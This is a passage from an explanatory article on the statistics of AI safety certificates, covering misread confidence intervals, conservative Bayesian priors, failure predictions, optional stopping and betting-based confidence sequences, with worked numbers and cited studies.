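The statement about a 95 percent probability is closest to "this model has a 95 percent probability of being safe", and 59 percent of the researchers accepted it. The last statement is wrong for a different reason: the true mean doesn't change from one experiment to the next, and neither does a model's failure rate. A correct version would say that 95 percent of the intervals contain the true mean.

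On average, the first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Only three researchers rejected all six. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

These averages are hard to interpret because someone guessing at random would accept three statements on average. The first-year students had never studied confidence intervals, so their answers reflect how plausible the statements sound more than any settled misunderstanding. The survey is good evidence that the researchers couldn't reliably recognise a false statement, but weaker evidence that most of them held one particular false belief. All the respondents were psychologists or psychology students in the Netherlands, and people who buy or evaluate AI systems may do better or worse.

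Teaching may contribute to this mistake. According to the Psychonomic Society article, Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers examined 23 introductory statistics textbooks and found that 17 repeat it when they define confidence intervals.

### Is "95 percent confident" correct?

The most disputed item in the survey used the word "confident". The dispute matters for AI certificates because most of them use that word too.

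A reader of Gelman's blog named Russell argued that "95 percent confident" is correct technical usage. He cited a well-known textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, which explains the word "confidence" as a reminder to students that the chances are in the sampling procedure. On this view, "we can be 95 percent confident" is shorthand for saying that the interval came from a method with 95 percent coverage.

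Gelman replied that "confident" already has a meaning in English. Some valid 95 percent methods occasionally produce an empty interval, and nobody can be 95 percent confident that an empty interval contains the true value. He accepted that the wording works well enough in many simple problems, but Naimi and Whitcomb (2020) call it misleading for any single interval.

In 2015, the psychologists Miller and Ulrich objected more broadly that respondents might have understood "probability" in an everyday sense that makes some of the six statements true. When someone tosses a coin and covers it, people still say that the probability of heads is 50 percent, although the coin has already landed. Similarly, they said, "95 percent confident" can mean that a statement is picked at random from a population of statements of which 95 percent are true, and that we have no other basis for judging it.

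Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, answered that there is nearly always another basis for the probability, because an interval belongs to many populations at once and each can have a different accuracy. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In one of their examples, a sample of ten people gives a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 0.4. A reliable source then reveals that the sample was 1.4 times as spread out as the population. Among samples with that much spread, 99.8 percent of the intervals contain the true mean, so the same interval now has two accuracies. They replaced "probability" with the made-up word "bunkiness" and got the same contradiction, so redefining the word doesn't help.

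The 100-model example has the same problem. A certificate issued to one of the ten good models belongs both to the population of all 100 runs, where 96.7 percent of the bounds are true, and to the population of issued certificates, where 69 percent are true. Seeing that a covered coin has landed gives no clue about which side is up, but a clean test result does give a clue about the model, and how to interpret it depends on which models were tested.

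Morey and colleagues also checked whether the answers fitted Miller and Ulrich's explanation. Someone who read the statements as Miller and Ulrich suggest would accept the first five and reject the sixth, but only seven of the 151 master's students and researchers did. The answers were also inconsistent under any meaning of "probability". If the true mean has a 95 percent probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95 percent probability of being above 0. Yet only 51 percent of those who accepted the narrower statement accepted the broader one.

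A reviewer also objected that a questionnaire with no correct answer is a trick, because respondents might have felt that at least one statement had to be true. Morey and colleagues replied that this could explain accepting one statement, but only 8 percent of respondents accepted exactly one, and about half accepted four or more. They answer that objection well, but they don't show how much of the result comes from guessing, since people who guess would often accept several statements.

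Russell's defence works reasonably well for certificates. "With 95 percent confidence" is a standard label for the method, and a Clopper-Pearson interval is never empty, so Gelman's example doesn't apply to it. But readers who don't know the definition may misunderstand the label. A certificate could avoid this by stating that a model that fails on 1 percent or more of prompts would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

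Hoekstra and colleagues think careful wording is worth the trouble even though a uniform prior gives almost the same number, partly because a tester who borrows the Bayesian conclusion skips the choice of a prior. They also connect the misreading to other mistakes. A researcher who treats a result as a direct measure of evidence can easily forget that its error rate depends on when they decided to stop collecting data and how many comparisons they made.

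## What more is needed to say how probable it is that a model is safe?

Calculating the probability that a model is safe also requires a prior, and statisticians have several ways to handle the lack of one. Some report only how much the result should change a reader's belief and leave the prior to the reader. Others ask an assessor for part of a prior and assume the worst about the rest, or work with a range of priors.

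### How far a result should move belief

The factor of 20 in the 100-model example came from a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result at one failure rate divided by its probability at another. For n prompts without a failure, the ratio between a higher rate $p_H$ and a lower rate $p_L$ is

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_H}{1-p_L}\right)^{n}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence for the lower rate.

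In the running example, 299 clean replies shift the odds between failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent towards the lower rate by a factor of 4.5. The factor is 15 when comparing 1 percent with 0.1 percent, and 20 when comparing 1 percent with a model that never fails. No other comparison with 1 percent can give a larger factor, because a model that never fails is certain to pass.

Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, uses the ratio to work out what safety benchmarks can prove. The widely used benchmark AdvBench has 520 adversarial prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, the ratio between harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent is only 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 44 percent.

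Kaur also calculates how many clean replies it takes to change, by a given factor, the odds that a model has some harm rate rather than half that rate.

| Higher rate | Prompts to move the odds 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01 percent | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001 percent | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

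Kaur assumes a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. A clean result on that many can't double the odds in favor of the lower failure rate once the higher rate is below about 0.0014 percent, or one prompt in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The cutoff depends on which two rates are compared. If the lower rate were zero, doubling the odds would take about half as many prompts.

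Kaur's comparison of a clean test with a single failure is easier to misread. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, one harmful reply in 520 gives a ratio of 1.54, which moves belief further than a clean test does. At a harm rate of 1 percent, Kaur reports that the clean test is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. But at that rate both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1 percent of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected and moves the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 7, compared with 14 for a clean test.

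The same formula works for attacks by skilled testers. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. Getting the same increase from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1 percent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 percent. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, the factor drops to 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make an attack informative. Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations, and a tester would have to measure them on reference models. The conclusion favours the expert testing that security companies sell, but readers can check the arithmetic.

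### Stating only part of a prior

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, which is more than most assessors can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent." Many priors fit that statement. The assessor uses the one that gives the safety claim the lowest probability after the test, and reports that probability.

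Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what this least favourable prior looks like. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is below some larger value p. After a clean test, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the whole of θ at exactly ε, because that is the good rate least likely to produce a clean test. It puts the rest just above p, because that is the bad rate most likely to produce one. After n clean prompts, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

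$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The table applies this formula to the running example, with p at 1 percent and ε at 0.1 percent.

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most 0.1 percent | Lowest probability of "below 1 percent" after 299 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 62 percent | 569 |
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 326 |
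| 90 percent | 99.3 percent | 83 |

An assessor has to be about 56 percent sure beforehand for the 299-prompt test to bring the probability up to 95 percent.

Zhao and colleagues used the method on self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A standard confidence calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

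RAND's total gives 95 percent confidence, which is different from the probability of at least 95 percent that the other two totals give if the assessor's starting belief was sound.

The method can't support a claim of a lower failure rate than the one in the assessor's stated belief. If the assessor has only stated a belief about whether the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, no number of clean prompts will support a claim that it is below 0.05 percent, because the least favourable prior puts no probability below 0.05 percent.

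The method also requires far more evidence once a failure occurs. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with 43 deaths would need 78.9 billion miles to support the claim that its death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. Once there has been a death, the assessor also has to state the lowest possible death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles. The least favourable prior puts all the safe cars at that limit, where even one death would be almost impossible, so each death is strong evidence that the car is not one of them.

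The same thing happens in the running example. An assessor who was 90 percent sure needs only 83 prompts if the model never fails. If it fails once, they need 764 prompts when they set the lowest possible failure rate at 0.001 percent, and 992 when they set it at 0.0001 percent. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson test requires 473 prompts with one failure.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the least favourable prior is consistent with what the assessor was willing to state, but the assessor doesn't have to hold it. So nobody has to believe that failure rates take only two values. If the claim holds under that prior, it holds under every other prior consistent with the stated belief.

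### Many tasks and a range of priors

A language model does many kinds of work, and a single failure rate can hide large differences between them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called HIP-LLM for this situation.

The method groups tasks into domains and subdomains. Success rates within a domain come from a shared prior, so results on one kind of coding task also inform the estimate for another. This helps most when a subdomain has little data. The assessor weights the subdomains by how often users are expected to need them. The assessor also specifies ranges instead of exact settings for the shared prior. Each combination of settings within those ranges produces its own posterior, and the method reports the band that contains them all.

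Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two coding benchmarks, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H. Their clearest result is that a model's overall success rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o answered 91 percent of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55 percent of those in RACE-H. Its overall success rate would be 87 percent if nine in ten questions resembled BoolQ, but 59 percent if nine in ten resembled RACE-H. For Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90 percent on BoolQ and 84 percent on RACE-H, the same change would lower the overall rate only from 89 to 85 percent.

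Some of the other figures are hard to trust. Haiku 3.5 had the highest raw score on RACE-H, 86 percent, yet the paper's description of the posteriors ranks it last of the four. In a simulation with large samples, two of the three reported medians for HIP-LLM lie outside their 90 percent intervals, which is impossible. The comparisons between models and methods depend on these numbers, but the idea of reporting a band doesn't.

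The benchmarks also have failure rates between 9 and 58 percent, so they don't show how wide the band would be near a 1 percent target. For example, suppose an assessor accepts any prior between the uniform one and a more pessimistic one that weights each failure rate in proportion to its size. After 299 prompts with no failures, the probability that the model meets the target ranges from 80 percent under the pessimistic prior to 95 percent under the uniform one.

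Priors matter less when the tester compares common outcomes. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes sampling several replies to each prompt and calculating a separate posterior for each prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, one model was preferred on 41 prompts in a single run, but it had more than a 75 percent chance of being preferred on only 23. The paper reports that using only a few replies per prompt did not make its estimates more sensitive to the prior. Those estimates summarise many prompts with mixed results, whereas a clean certification test records no failures.

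### How many failures to expect

Someone about to use a model may care less about its failure rate than about what will happen over the next 10,000 prompts. An upper bound on the failure rate isn't enough to predict that. If the rate is below 1 percent, 10,000 prompts will produce fewer than 100 failures on average, but that average could be 90 or zero.

A prior makes a prediction possible. After n clean prompts, a uniform prior becomes a posterior with density $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. A model with failure rate p gets through m more prompts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^m$. Averaging this over the posterior gives

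$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With n = 299, this becomes 300/(300 + m).

| Further prompts | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 percent |
| 15 | 95.2 percent |
| 100 | 75 percent |
| 299 | 50.1 percent |
| 10,000 | 2.9 percent |

A buyer with this prior can be 95 percent sure that the next 15 replies will all be acceptable. The chance that the model would repeat its clean test result is only about 50 percent. Over 10,000 prompts, the buyer should expect about 33 failures.

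One failure barely changes the prediction for the next reply. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), again with a uniform prior, derives a probability of n/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds after n trials with exactly one failure. For 299 prompts this is 99.3 percent, compared with 99.7 percent after a clean test, yet the model loses the certificate. The failure matters more over more prompts, lowering the chance of another 299 clean replies from 50 to 25 percent.

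Long-range predictions depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the buyer uses the mixture from the 100-model example, where nine in ten models fail on 1.1 percent of prompts and the rest on 0.1 percent. The chance of another 299 clean replies is then 52 percent, close to the uniform prior's answer, but the chance of 10,000 clean replies is 0.003 percent, compared with 2.9 percent under the uniform prior. Almost all of that 2.9 percent comes from failure rates far below 0.1 percent. The mixture rules those rates out, and 299 prompts are too few to show whether it should.

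### The cases outside the bound

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a practical case of the same problem. A utility company wanted to show a regulator that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Showing this with 99 percent confidence takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure.

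Littlewood and Wright suspect that people who get such a result then treat the failure rate as if it were one in 1,000, because 99 percent sounds almost certain. They call this view "dangerously misleading". Even if the 99 percent were a probability, there would still be a 1 percent chance that the rate was higher, by an unknown amount. If the software failed every time in that case, the overall chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.1 percent, 11 times the target.

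If a model has a 95 percent probability of failing on fewer than 1 percent of prompts, its chance of failing on the next prompt is almost 6 percent in the same worst case. A clean test makes that worst case very unlikely, but the buyer needs a prior to calculate how unlikely. With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is above 2 percent is only 0.2 percent after 299 clean replies.

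Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99 percent chance of no failures in a given number of future demands. A prediction makes the limits of a test easier to see. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99 percent chance of no failures in the next 46 demands, a 90 percent chance for the next 500, and an 82 percent chance for the next 1,000.

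Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, checked how far these predictions depend on the fine detail of the uniform prior. They kept only two facts about the prior and let the rest of it be as unfavourable as possible. In one version, the two facts were that the failure rate has a one in a million chance of being at most one in a million, and a one in 10,000 chance of being at most one in 10,000. Across the three predictions and three versions of the two facts, the software needed between about 39,000 and 52,000 clean demands instead of 4,602.

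So a prior that looks cautious can still add a lot of confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Whether a prior is cautious also depends on the claim. The least favourable prior for a prediction differs from the one for a bound, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

### Who chooses the prior?

The usual objection to all these methods is that a prior is a matter of opinion, and the developer has a strong interest in which one the assessor adopts. In the running example, the test requires 569 clean prompts if the assessor starts out 10 percent sure that the failure rate is very low, but only 83 if the developer persuades the assessor to be 90 percent sure. The ordinary certificate uses no prior, so a developer cannot shorten its test this way.

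But someone eventually has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision involves a prior even if nobody writes it down. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, release makes sense only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. Suppose L is 100, "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1 percent and "acceptable" means 0.5 percent. The model then needs 915 clean replies if the starting odds are even, and 1,351 if they are 9 to 1 that it is unsafe.

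An evaluator who releases the model after 299 clean replies is therefore acting as if the odds that it was unsafe were already below about 1 to 22. They may have good reasons to think so, but others can't examine those reasons if the certificate includes only the 95 percent confidence level.

Littlewood and Wright note instead that, with a uniform prior, the Bayesian test for a bound is exactly one demand shorter than the classical one. They argue that someone who dislikes priors could therefore accept the uniform one as a rough description of their own views. This works for the bound, but it is a weak argument for using the same prior to predict 10,000 prompts ahead, where the choice of prior can change the answer by a factor of several hundred.

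A stronger defence of conservative priors is that outsiders can audit them. The method uses only the beliefs the assessor has stated, so the developer can't hide an assumption in the shape of the prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a belief on the record of similar systems, using the proportion of those that passed the same checks and turned out to be as safe as hoped. A regulator could look up that record and dispute that one number.

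For language models, that record may be short, and a new version may not resemble the old one. Zhao and colleagues warn that even steady improvement doesn't guarantee that the latest update made a system safer. Salako and Muhammad say that researchers still don't know the best way to turn varied evidence into partial beliefs.

Given these difficulties, it seems best to keep the developer's prior out of the certificate. The evaluator can publish the ordinary bound alongside a table of the least favourable probabilities for several starting beliefs, with the rows fixed before the test. Buyers who trust the developer and buyers who don't can then use different rows.

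## What happens to the 95 percent if testing stops when the result looks good?

The ordinary bound is true at least 95 percent of the time only if the tester chose the number of prompts in advance. A tester who finds one failure in 299 prompts may send a few hundred more to see whether the bound improves. Statisticians use the term optional stopping for deciding when to end a test based on its results so far.

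### A tester who checks after every prompt

Suppose a model fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts, so a "below 1 percent" certificate would be false. The tester computes the Clopper-Pearson bound after every prompt and issues the certificate as soon as the bound drops below 1 percent.

Only four of the first 773 checks can produce a certificate. These are the checks at prompt 299 with no failures so far, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. A model that fails once in the first 299 prompts cannot get a certificate until prompt 473, because the bound for one failure stays above 1 percent until then.

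To find the chance of a false certificate, we count the sequences of passes and failures that reach each of these points without earning a certificate earlier. A sequence with k failures in n prompts has probability $0.01^k\times 0.99^{n-k}$.

- At 299 prompts, the only such sequence is 299 passes.
- At 473 prompts, the one failure must lie among the first 299 prompts, or the tester would already have stopped. That leaves 299 places for it.
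- At 628 prompts, both failures must lie among the first 473, and at least one among the first 299. There are 111,628 ways to place two failures among 473 prompts. In 15,051 of them both come after prompt 299, which leaves 96,577.
- At 773 prompts, the same reasoning leaves 31,632,107 ways to place three failures.

| Prompts | Failures | Sequences | Chance of a certificate at this point | Chance of a certificate so far |
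|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1 | 4.95 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 473 | 1 | 299 | 2.60 percent | 7.6 percent |
| 628 | 2 | 96,577 | 1.79 percent | 9.3 percent |
| 773 | 3 | 31,632,107 | 1.38 percent | 10.7 percent |

Any one of these four tests, planned on its own, would certify this model less than 5 percent of the time. A tester who stops at the first one that passes certifies it 10.7 percent of the time, so coverage at this failure rate drops from 95 to 89 percent. Readers can't detect this from the record, because a properly planned test could also report "one failure in 473 prompts".

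### If the tester never gives up

A fifth chance, at 913 prompts with four failures, brings the total to 11.8 percent. If the tester is willing to continue forever, the total rises to 100 percent.

The reason is a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. After n prompts, this model should have failed about n/100 times, but the actual count wanders above and below that figure. The bound drops below 1 percent roughly when the count is 1.645 standard deviations too low. The theorem states that the deepest dips, measured in standard deviations, keep growing in proportion to

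$$\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}.$$

This expression grows very slowly, from about 2.0 at a thousand prompts to 2.3 at a million and 2.5 at a billion. But it has no upper limit, so the count will eventually dip past 1.645 standard deviations, or past any stricter fixed threshold. The theorem describes the long run and gives no timing for the first dip. In the first 913 prompts, the borderline model has only an 11.8 percent chance of one.

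Repeated checking helps clearly worse models much less. A model that fails on 1.1 percent of prompts has a 3.7 percent chance of passing the planned 299-prompt test and a 7.4 percent chance of earning a certificate by prompt 773. For a model that fails on 2 percent, the chance rises only from 0.24 to 0.30 percent, and it stays at about 0.3 percent however long the tester continues. Such a model's excess failures grow in proportion to the number of prompts, while random variation in the count grows only about as fast as the square root of that number. After 10,000 prompts it should have failed about 200 times, but a certificate would allow only about 83 failures, which is more than eight standard deviations below 200.

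Optional stopping is therefore mostly a danger with models whose failure rates are at or just above the target. Developers may often submit such models, because they have little reason to keep improving a model once in-house results are close to the target.

In the earlier example of 100 candidates, 90 models failed on 1.1 percent of prompts and ten on 0.1 percent. If the evaluator certifies each model the first time it passes at one of the four opportunities, the expected number of certificates rises from 10.7 to 16.6, and the share that are false rises from 31 to 40 percent. Each of the ten better models also has a higher chance of a certificate, up from 74 to 99 percent, so a tester who keeps going after an unlucky failure isn't necessarily trying to cheat.

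### Measurements of the effect

In 1940 the mathematician William Feller suggested that some striking results from card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception might have arisen because the experimenters stopped at favourable moments. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969, in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*.

In one of their cases, an experimenter tests a fair coin for bias in either direction after every toss, at a nominal error rate of 5 percent. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, reproduces this case with 10,000 simulated experiments per setting. The experimenter wrongly declared the coin biased in 17 percent of experiments within 50 tosses, 23 percent within 100, and 26 percent within 150. These rates are higher than in the certificate example partly because the experimenter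 can be wrong in two directions, and partly because a coin gives many more chances to cross the threshold than a model that rarely fails.

Even a few looks at the data can raise the error rate well above 5 percent. *Error control*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, simulates five equally spaced looks at a comparison of two groups and finds an error rate of 14 percent. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at the data from a medical trial raise the rate to nearly 20 percent. His remedy for trials with ten planned looks was to use a threshold of 1.07 percent at each look.

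Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured the effect on leaderboards, which rank language models by their average scores on shared test questions. They simulated six models of equal ability answering 2,000 questions and checked the rankings at 200 equally spaced points. Any claim that one model was better than another was therefore false. Two standard statistical tests, each with a nominal error rate of 5 percent, produced at least one false claim in 30 percent and 51 percent of runs. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3 and 3.6 percent, so repeated checking caused the excess.

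Khosravi and Huo's method produced a false claim in 1.6 percent of runs with 200 looks at the data. It is anytime-valid, meaning its error guarantee holds at all sample sizes at once, and so under any stopping rule.

Exact ties on a leaderboard correspond to a model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts. When Khosravi and Huo instead spaced the models' abilities 0.4 percentage points apart, the error rates of the standard methods fell to 4.6 and 11.7 percent. The figures of 30 and 51 percent therefore describe an unfavourable case, although people most want to know the order of models that are close competitors.

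### Stops that do no harm

Stopping early can reduce an upper bound's 95 percent confidence only when good results make the tester more likely to stop and issue a certificate. Suppose the tester plans to run 299 prompts and certify the model only if it never fails. If the model fails on prompt 40, the tester can stop and refuse the certificate, because the remaining 259 prompts could not change the decision. The chance of certifying a model that fails 1 percent of the time is still 4.95 percent.

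A tester who stops there may still want to report a bound. The ordinary bound for one failure in 40 prompts is 11.3 percent, and it remains valid under this plan. A tester who has planned 473 prompts and will allow one failure can also stop at the second failure. Stopping at these failures saves a lot of money on bad models, because a model that fails on 5 percent of prompts reaches its first failure after 20 prompts on average.

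Stopping for a reason that has nothing to do with the replies is also harmless. If a computer breaks down after 340 prompts, the tester can compute the bound with n = 340. The same is true if the budget runs out, as long as whoever set it had not seen the results.

For a lower bound, the problem is stopping when the result looks bad. A tester who stops as soon as failures are frequent enough to push the lower bound above some target will raise too many false alarms.

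### Certifying by betting

A tester who wants to continue after a failure without losing the guarantee can treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with wealth of 1 and bets that the model fails on 0.1 percent of prompts rather than 1 percent. Each pass multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The tester issues a "below 1 percent" certificate when the wealth reaches 20.

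These factors make the gambler's wealth equal to the likelihood ratio between the two rates, turned so that large values favour the lower one.

If the model really fails on 1 percent of prompts, this is a fair bet. The average factor for one prompt is

$$0.99\times\frac{0.999}{0.99}+0.01\times 0.1=0.999+0.001=1.$$

If the model fails more often, the gambler loses on average. At a failure rate of 2 percent, for example, the average factor is 0.991.

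A gambler who can't go into debt can't raise their average wealth above its starting value in a fair or unfavourable game by choosing when to quit. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and quits on reaching 20, and let P be the probability of ever reaching 20. Their average final wealth is at least 20P, since wealth is never negative. It is also at most 1, so P is at most 1/20, or 5 percent.

This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It covers every sample size at once, so the tester can check after every prompt, pause, extend the test, or change their mind about when to stop. If the model's failure rate is 1 percent or higher, the chance of a false certificate is still no more than 5 percent.

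| Failures | Prompts, planned in advance | Prompts, by betting | Chance so far of a false certificate, ordinary bound at every check | Chance so far of a false certificate, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 5.0 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 7.6 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 9.3 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 | 10.7 percent | 4.9 percent |

The last two columns are for a model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts. Its chance of getting a certificate approaches 100 percent with the ordinary bound as testing continues, but never exceeds 5 percent with betting.

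Betting takes 33 more prompts than the planned test if the model never fails, 114 more with one failure, and 214 more with two. In return, the tester doesn't have to guess beforehand how many failures to allow. A model that fails on 0.1 percent of prompts has a 72 percent chance of a certificate at prompt 332, a 90 percent chance by prompt 587, and a 98 percent chance by prompt 1,098. If the tester continues until the wealth reaches 20, certification takes about 445 prompts on average for such a model. The planned test that allows three failures also certifies about 99 percent of these models, but each certificate takes 773 prompts.

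A simpler remedy is to schedule the four looks in advance and split the 5 percent evenly among them. At 1.25 percent per look, the first certificate requires 437 clean prompts. Betting requires fewer because it accounts for the overlap between successive looks.

### Choosing the bet

The gambler's guess of 0.1 percent affects how quickly a model can earn a certificate, but not the guarantee. But if the model's true failure rate is above about 0.39 percent, the gambler's wealth tends to shrink, so a model that fails on 0.5 percent of prompts may never earn a certificate even though it meets the target. Betting on 0.5 percent instead would help that model, but a model with no failures would then need 595 prompts to earn a certificate.

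The boldest gambler bets that the model never fails. Their wealth grows by a factor of 1/0.99 after each pass, reaches 20 after 299 clean prompts, and drops to zero at the first failure. This bet is equivalent to the original 299-prompt test. It also shows in another way why refusing the certificate at the first failure is harmless, since the gambler then has nothing left to bet.

The tester can also divide the starting wealth among several gamblers with different guesses and add up what they have. The total is still fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. Khosravi and Huo do this for leaderboards, where five gamblers stake between 3 and 50 percent of their wealth on one model outscoring another. By averaging over the five, the tester doesn't need to know how far apart the two models are.

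On real benchmark data, with a single look planned for the halfway point, their method confirmed at least as many differences between models as the strongest standard method on five of six benchmarks. At earlier planned looks, the standard methods confirmed more differences.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The gambler with a wealth of 20 gives a yes-or-no answer about one target. To get a bound, the tester runs a separate gambler against every possible failure rate. The upper bound after n prompts, $U_n$, is the highest rate against which the gambler has not yet reached 20. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which satisfies

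$$P(p\le U_n\text{ for every }n\ge 1)\ge 0.95.$$

The Clopper-Pearson rule gives a bound that holds with at least 95 percent probability for each n separately. The bounds in a confidence sequence hold for all n together with at least that probability, so the bound is still valid whenever the tester stops.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) applied confidence sequences to randomized smoothing, a way of protecting image classifiers against tiny malicious changes. A program adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. Certifying that small changes can't alter this answer requires a lower bound on how often it comes up. The usual practice was to run the classifier 100,000 times for every image and compute one Clopper-Pearson bound at the end.

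Voráček points out two problems with fixing the number of runs at 100,000 in advance. Ten runs may be enough to show that an image can't get a certificate, and then the other 99,990 are wasted. Or 100,000 runs may be too few, and the tester can't add more because the single bound has used up the whole permitted error. A confidence sequence solves both problems.

One of Voráček's methods needs only the ordinary bound. The tester computes it whenever the number of samples reaches a power of two, and divides the permitted error among these looks. The look at $2^k$ samples gets the total divided by k(k + 1), and these shares add up to the total. In the running example, the tester could issue the first certificate after 1,024 clean prompts, about three times as many as the betting test requires. The betting test checks only one target and doesn't have to give a useful bound at every sample size.

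Several papers in 2026 apply confidence sequences and related bets to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark, so that an evaluator can stop once the estimate is precise enough. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) use them to certify that a particular answer is a model's most common one. Their motivating case is an emergency room where a model's score determines how soon a patient sees a doctor. They note that the certificate doesn't show that the most common answer is correct.

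The choice of formula makes a large difference when failures are rare. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), which tests explanations of how neural networks work internally, gives both a simple confidence sequence and a betting one. The simple sequence works for any score between 0 and 1, but its margin depends only on the number of trials and the confidence level. In the running example, it would need about 139,000 clean prompts to bring the upper bound below 1 percent. In Asiaee's experiments on small networks, betting reduced the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30.

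*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) comes closest to a failure-rate certificate. Its failure rate is the probability that a model gives a false or otherwise invalid answer to one question. A program samples answers until it certifies that this rate is within a chosen limit, shows that it isn't, or gives up. With the margin in the paper's formula, certifying a limit of 1 percent would take about 32,300 answers, all of them valid. A sharper version of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that this margin is slightly too small to stay valid however long sampling continues when the failure rate is near 50 percent. At rates near 1 percent, the margin is much wider than necessary.

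### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians think the tester's stopping plan should make no difference. Suppose a model passes 298 prompts and fails on the 299th. If the tester planned to send 299 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.58 percent. If the tester planned to stop at the first failure, the same replies give an exact upper bound of 1.00 percent, because a model can do better under that plan only by passing more prompts before it fails.

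A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on which plan the tester had. It combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the observed results at each possible failure rate. The likelihood is proportional to $p(1-p)^{298}$ under both plans, so with a uniform prior, both give a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 1.57 percent.

Under the stopping rule principle, conclusions should not depend on the reason for stopping. The statistician George Barnard proposed it in the 1940s. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Leonard Savage, a prominent early Bayesian, who thought the principle "patently wrong" when he heard it from Barnard in 1952, but later found it "patently right" and could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

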